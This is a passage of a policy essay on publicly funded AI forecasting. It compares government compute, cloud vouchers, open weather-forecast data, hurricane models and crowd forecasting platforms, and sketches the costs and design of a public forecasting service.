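Confidential records are a good reason for a government to run models on its own computers, but that doesn't require a national supercomputer. The 5,000 GPU hours in the example are less than one chip running all year. A large model needs several chips just to load, but one or two servers in a ministry building might be enough. A research machine shared by hundreds of teams may also need extra security before a ministry can use it for secret work. DSIT plans to check whether possible hosts for its new system can meet an enhanced security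 standard.

The need for independent research is a better argument for public funding, because companies that sell forecasts have an interest in how much a bigger compute budget appears to help. A public grant could easily pay for the $30,000 tournament experiment suggested earlier, with one bot entered at two compute budgets.

During the NAIRR pilot, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, according to NSF. Researchers who depend on a company's credits may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it. Public money would let them buy access at the ordinary price instead. To study a model's internal workings or retrain it, researchers also need chips and an open-weight model.

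Public machines could also help when AI companies run short of chips and limit customers' use. Shortages are most likely to hurt in a crisis, when many organisations want forecasts at once. The UK government's *AI open access call* reserves the right to pause researchers' access to AIRR for "urgent national requirements", so officials could free up thousands of chips at short notice. They would still have to use an open-weight model, but its forecasts would be much better than no forecasts.

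The same fallback gives a government some bargaining power. If a company doubles its prices or refuses to protect a ministry's data, the ministry can move to the public machine. It would then have to rely on the best open-weight model, so its threat to leave is fairly credible for routine forecasts and much less so for questions that need the strongest models.

### Old chips, queues and suppliers

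A public computer can benefit from better algorithms by running newer open-weight models, but it keeps its old chips. If commercial prices fall fivefold a year and algorithms account for only a threefold fall, as Gundlach and colleagues' lower figure implies, the machine falls behind commercial services by a factor of about 1.7 a year, or nearly 5 after three years. This probably overstates the problem, because some of the fall in prices comes from competition between companies, which doesn't make old chips less useful. Building in stages also helps, and DSIT plans to add new hardware as it becomes available.

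Slow allocation can make a grant useless for an urgent question. NAIRR promises a decision within three months, and users then wait one to three weeks to start. The British open access call closed on 17 July 2026, and the first projects could begin on 24 August. Either programme would have been too slow for a forecast about an August election.

But applicants can sometimes avoid long queues. LUMI, a European supercomputing centre, describes an AI factory route through which newcomers get access within two working days and requests for up to 50,000 GPU hours are approved within four working days. A ministry could also apply once for a year's computing time and use it whenever a question came up.

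Public programmes may benefit suppliers more than users. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the gigafactories would still use American chips, although one of their aims is to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders get hardware.

Under the gigafactory call, public bodies would buy computing time as an "anchor customer", making construction less risky for private investors. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this as guaranteed demand. Unlike a plain subsidy, the arrangement gives the public computing in return. But if governments commit years ahead to a fixed price and the market price then falls, taxpayers bear the loss. A few thousand GPU hours for forecasting would not justify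 that risk, so the case for gigafactories must depend on other uses.

### Vouchers and negotiated access

A voucher lets its holder buy computing or model access from a commercial supplier. The UK government tested a similar scheme in July 2026. Its *Cloud access call* offered about 20 small firms up to £400,000 each in cloud credits for AI research and development. Firms had one week to apply, and a ballot would choose among them if too many qualified.

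Those vouchers are far larger than a forecaster needs. The maximum total was about £8 million, which could instead give 266 organisations £30,000 each. That would buy each of them 10,000 forecasts a year at £3. Holders could switch to a better model as soon as it came out, and the government wouldn't own any ageing chips. The money would still go to suppliers, and some of it would pay for forecasts that firms would have bought anyway. The British call tried to limit spending of this second kind by asking applicants what difference the support would make. A forecasting scheme could also favour charities and local authorities, because the advantages that competing firms gained from vouchers would partly cancel out.

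Vouchers only cover services that companies sell. A government could negotiate for other kinds of access, such as guaranteed capacity in an emergency, a copy of a closed model on its own servers, or early use of an unreleased one. NAIRR already relies on donations, a weaker kind of agreement. During NAIRR's pilot phase, Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change, and Nvidia offered $24 million of cloud computing. But in January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google cloud services as "on pause". A ministry that relies on forecasts would therefore want a contract instead of a donation.

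Governments wouldn't get good terms just by buying forecasts together. If 1,000 public bodies each spent $30,000 a year, their combined $30 million would be less than 0.05% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. They have more leverage as large buyers of other AI services and as the authorities that approve new data centres and their power connections.

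## Shared forecasts: weather services and open forecasting platforms

A government can also pay for a forecast once and publish it for everyone. Weather services have done this for more than a century, and they depend on one another's observations. People at more than a thousand sites around the world release weather balloons at the same moment. Rea (2025), in *WMO Systems for Global and National Benefit*, follows the readings from a balloon launched at Giles, in central Australia. The Australian weather bureau shares them over a network coordinated by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency. Forecasting centres in Europe, China, the US and elsewhere feed them into models of the whole atmosphere. Forecasting more than a day or two ahead requires observations from the whole planet, so a country that used only its own readings would do much worse.

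Rea puts the cost of the world's weather infrastructure at about $10 billion a year and cites a 2015 WMO estimate that its services are worth $160 billion a year. The two figures come from different exercises, so their ratio of 16 to 1 is only a rough guide. The network also has large gaps. WMO's *New study shows socio-economic benefits of weather observations* attributes many of the gaps in Africa, South America, Asia and small island states to a lack of money. Norman's *New report highlights importance of global surface-based observation network* (2021) cites an estimate by the World Bank, WMO and the UK Met Office that better collection and exchange of surface readings would bring more than $5 billion a year in extra benefits.

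There is better evidence on hurricanes in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024), which studied the 31 hurricanes that hit the continental US between 2005 and 2022. Counties forecast to have hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protection than counties forecast to have weaker winds. When the forecast wind speed was 10 metres a second too low, damage in the county was $220 million higher than it would have been with a perfect forecast. Molina and Rudik estimate that forecast improvements since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane, which is more than the US government's budget for weather forecasting in 2015. The federal agency that runs the forecasts funded the study, but some of the results are unfavourable to the agency because they include the cost of its mistakes.

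Like a health ministry's flu forecasts, hurricane forecasts have a large payoff without any exclusivity.

### Opening Europe's forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which 35 states support, used to sell licences for its data. *From Licensing to Open Access* (Pidduck, Modigliani and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by ECMWF staff, reports that the licences earned about €135 million between 2008 and 2025. Customers were not allowed to pass the data on, and ECMWF relied largely on rival customers to report each other for doing so.

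On 1 October 2025, ECMWF opened its whole catalogue of real-time forecasts, and anyone can now reuse them for any purpose if they credit the source. Meteorological Technology International reports that a subset at 25 km resolution is free to download, but customers may have to pay for delivery of the rest. Users downloaded about 200 million files in November, twice as many as in June, according to ECMWF's *Open Data Transition*.

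ECMWF still sells earlier access to its forecasts. It removed a one-hour delay on the free data, but customers on its higher service tiers can have each forecast sent to them as soon as it is ready, before the public release. It also planned to add free 9 km resolution forecasts during 2026, with a two-hour delay. ECMWF's customers include energy companies and commodity traders. A gas trader who learns about a cold spell two hours before users of the free data could gain far more than the delivery charge, while a farmer would lose little by waiting.

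Pidduck and colleagues report that more than 93% of the organisations that used to pay for data kept a service agreement in the first six months. But most contracts last a year, so some customers may not have had a chance to leave yet.

### A private model in a public service

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes official forecasts of each storm's path and wind speed. In 2025 it started using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind. The NHC's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly more accurately than the official forecasts did from 12 to 72 hours ahead.

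The gap was wider in 2026. By 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic and Pacific were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The two were about equally accurate on intensity. In October, conventional models initially forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly forecast the Florida Panhandle. But the NHC's blend of models predicted the storm's strength better, according to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

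The NHC could have published more accurate tracks in 2026 by copying DeepMind's. It didn't, partly because the model's forecasts can jump around every few hours. A county may do better with a slightly less accurate forecast that changes gradually than with one that leads it to start an evacuation, cancel it and start again. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track errors were smaller overall, but a former NHC branch chief thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

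Good results from one AI model also don't carry over to others. ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks very well in 2025 but had essentially no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A weather service that had adopted the model because of its track forecasts alone could have badly underestimated a storm's winds.

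Hurricanes are also a good use for extra test-time compute. DeepMind's system produced 50 scenarios at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. Suppose the model gives a storm a 1% chance of suddenly becoming much stronger. The chance that none of the scenarios includes this is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% with 50 scenarios

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004% with 1,000 scenarios

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that one 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on a single AI chip, so 1,000 forecasts take less than 17 chip-hours. Many weather services could afford that. But running more forecasts doesn't correct an error they all share, and the same is true of repeated runs of a forecasting agent.

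Other forecasters can run the models Google had used in the hurricane season, because Google published their code and trained parameters in August 2026. The release did not include WeatherNext 3, a newer experimental system that Google was running by September. Google also restricts redistribution of its experimental real-time forecasts, under terms that Pidduck and colleagues found almost identical to ECMWF's old licence.

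The public and private sides both gain from the arrangement. Google gets regular feedback from NHC forecasters, and it trained its model partly on expert records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, points out in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that developers trained the AI models on a baseline built with physics-based ones. If governments cut spending on observations and physics-based models because AI forecasts are so good, they could weaken the next generation of AI models too. AIP's *The week of March 16 2026* (2026) reported on plans to dismantle the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a large US research centre. The future of its main supercomputer, which researchers use to predict how hurricanes and wildfires behave, was undecided.

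### Crowd forecasts for governments

Governments have tried something similar for political and economic events. In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament in which teams of researchers competed to forecast world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, identified the volunteers who became known as superforecasters.

The agencies also ran a prediction market for their own staff. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted the same questions on the market. The reports expressed likelihood in words, which experienced analysts who had not taken part in the market translated into probabilities. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe crowd forecasting platforms as more accurate than traditional intelligence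 analysis. Their interviews with officials suggested three main reasons why agencies hadn't adopted them: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers with no interest in probabilities, and officials who didn't know how accurate the platforms were. More computing power would not have removed any of these obstacles.

The best-known American successor began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and moved in 2024 to the research organisation RAND as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In May 2025, RAND (2025) still wanted it to become the world's leading source of crowd forecasts on policy, but RAND has since closed the platform, leaving a read-only archive of its results. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people made about 200,000 forecasts, and 298 questions were scored. The NHC issued almost as many Atlantic forecasts (240) as there were scored questions in 2025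 alone, even though the season was quieter than usual. Having so many forecasts to check each year helps explain why weather forecasters can learn from their mistakes so much faster.

RAND's users included its own researchers studying Russian disinformation and Chinese chipmaking, and an unnamed US government body that wanted forecasts about security hotspots. But RAND (2024) mostly described how people planned to use the forecasts and did not identify a decision that had changed.

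The British government launched the forecasting platform Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020. Its users were civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies, who forecast questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Cosmic Bazaar had about 2,000 participants when INFER (2023) announced that the two platforms would compare forecasts on identical questions. It is hard to tell from public sources how active Cosmic Bazaar is now. Metaculus is still running, and anyone can read its leaderboard and download some of the bots that compete there.

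People who work on forecasting disagree about whether it has changed decisions. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* estimates that people have put thousands of person-years into forecasting, and argues that funders should stop because the large benefits haven't appeared. A reply in *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?* points out that British ministers' teams, senior US officials and the safety teams of AI developers have all used forecasts. But an official can read a forecast and still do what they had already planned. Molina and Rudik could compare the hurricane forecasts counties received with what the government then spent on those counties. There seems to be no comparable study of political forecasts.

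### What publication does to an edge

Publishing a forecast removes its owner's edge, and it also reduces what a richer rival can gain from a better one. Take the earlier prediction market, in which every 1,000 contracts bought raise the price by 1 cent, and ignore fees. The price is 50 cents and the true chance is 70%. An ordinary forecast puts the chance at 60%, and a more expensive one puts it at 65%. A trader who is alone in the market and buys until the price equals her forecast can expect these profits:

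| | Trader with the 60% forecast | Trader with the 65% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecast is public | $1,500 | $1,875 |
| The 60% forecast is public | $0 | $375 |

If other traders believe the published forecast, the price immediately rises to 60 cents. The trader with the better forecast then makes 80% less, even though her forecast is as good as before. A public forecast can therefore shrink the advantage of a big budget without giving anyone else more computing power.

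People outside the market gain as well. A hospital manager who would otherwise have guessed 50% can cut their error from 20 points to 10 for free. But the owner of the 60% forecast would give up $1,500 by publishing it, so a government or charity usually has to pay for public forecasts.

Published forecasts may also be useful without changing any particular decision. In a comment on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, someone who works on annual surveys of AI forecasts says the surveys aim to establish common knowledge about how fast AI is moving compared with what people expected. That aim seems reasonable, but it makes the surveys' benefits very hard to measure.

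### Questions, secrets and manipulation

Hurricane forecasters answer much the same questions for every storm, such as where it will go and how strong it will be. But somebody has to choose the questions for a political forecasting service, and officials may prefer to avoid awkward ones, such as whether their own project will finish on time.

Even a list of questions can give away secrets. If a defence ministry asks how likely a particular port is to run out of fuel, a rival learns that the ministry is worried about it. RAND notes that INFER's founders hoped to add classified government sites to their public one. Analysts could then start from the public forecast and privately adjust it using classified information. The public would still get a useful baseline, and the agency would keep the advantage of its secret information.

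A published forecast is also worth manipulating. Suppose eight of ten forecasters give an event a 30% chance, and a company pays the other two to say 99%. The average rises to about 44%, but the median (the middle forecast) stays at 30%. The median offers much less protection if the company plants false articles that all the AI forecasters read. A service would need to check the sources behind any sudden change in the forecast.

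Unlike forecasts of a hurricane's path, some forecasts can change what happens. A government might release its fuel reserves after a forecast gives a 60% chance of a shortage. If the shortage never happens, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.36, even though it may have been right about what would have happened without the release. The service could publish a separate forecast for the case where the government does nothing, but AI models are weaker at conditional questions, and nobody could score that forecast once the government had acted. Publishing a forecast could also do harm. Depositors who read that a bank has a 30% chance of failing may withdraw their money and make it fail, so a sensible service would keep some forecasts private.

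### When everyone makes the same mistake

In 2025 the main US physics-based weather model, the GFS, had its largest five-day Atlantic track errors in 20 years. The NHC's official forecasts usually suffer when the GFS does badly, but this time they were better than their five-year average. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) suggests that DeepMind's model was the reason. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that combining AI and physics-based models helps because they work differently and so make different errors. Most current AI weather models are trained on similar sets of historical data, so if weather services replaced their physics-based models with several AI ones, they might be less protected against a shared mistake, even with just as many forecasts.

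Shared errors can also hurt the people who use the forecasts. Suppose ten hospitals hire temporary nurses for the winter, and each relies on a forecast that has a 10% chance of being much too low. If the forecasts are independent, on average one hospital will be short of nurses, and the others can usually lend it some. If all ten use the same forecast, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that every hospital is short at once and none can lend nurses to the others.

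A better shared forecast might cut that chance to 5%. The average number of hospitals short of nurses would halve, but a shortage at all ten would still be far more likely than with independent forecasts. The hospitals could use the shared forecast and keep a joint reserve of nurses for the years when it is wrong.

Keeping forecasts private would not solve this problem, because the strongest general AI models made very similar predictions in the controlled experiments. Ten hospitals that each bought their own forecast might well make the same mistake. A public service could at least show where different models disagree.

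### A design for a public service

Most parts of a public forecasting service already exist in proposals or at weather services. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes a standard method for turning policy questions into precise ones, a review of whether each is suitable and relevant, and a faster process for crises. To stop officials from avoiding awkward subjects, auditors and opposition politicians could choose a fifth of the questions.

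Suppose the service covers 500 questions. Three AI systems from different developers forecast each one every week, and a small staff checks the most important answers. The service publishes the median, the three separate forecasts and the reasons at a fixed time, so that nobody can buy an early look, as Thomson Reuters' clients did with the Michigan index. At $3 a forecast, the cost of the forecasts is

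500 questions × 3 systems × 52 weeks × $3 = $234,000 a year

Ten staff at $150,000 each would cost another $1.5 million, so computing would be less than a seventh of the total.

The federation also wants decision-makers to review the forecasts in their regular briefings. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) similarly argues for fitting forecasts into the methods intelligence analysts already use. A department could go further and write down in advance what it would do at different probabilities. A health ministry might commit to recruiting nurses if the forecast chance of a bad flu season rose above 60%. Anyone could then check whether the forecast had changed what the ministry did.

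The service should also publish an annual review like the NHC's, which measures skill as the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than a simple baseline's. The NHC's baseline for storm tracks is a statistical model that uses past storms and the current storm's motion but not the current state of the atmosphere. In 2025 the official Atlantic forecasts had a skill of 52% at 12 hours and 72% at 48 hours. For a political forecasting service, a good baseline would be one cheap commercial forecast per question.

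That baseline would also test the most serious objection to the service, which is that anyone can already buy a good forecast for a few dollars. One reply is that companies choose which of their results to publish, and a small charity can't afford to test them. An independent record of every forecast would help all buyers, including those who then used a commercial service. Sharing the cost is a poorer reply, because 100 public bodies that each paid $3 for the same forecast would spend only $300 in total.

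The objection is therefore stronger against producing public forecasts than against scoring them. Governments could also improve everyone's forecasts by publishing better statistics and court records, much as weather services share their observations. A sensible trial would run for two years. If the service's forecasts turned out to be little or no more accurate than the cheap forecast, the government could stop paying for its own forecasts and keep the public questions and the scoring.
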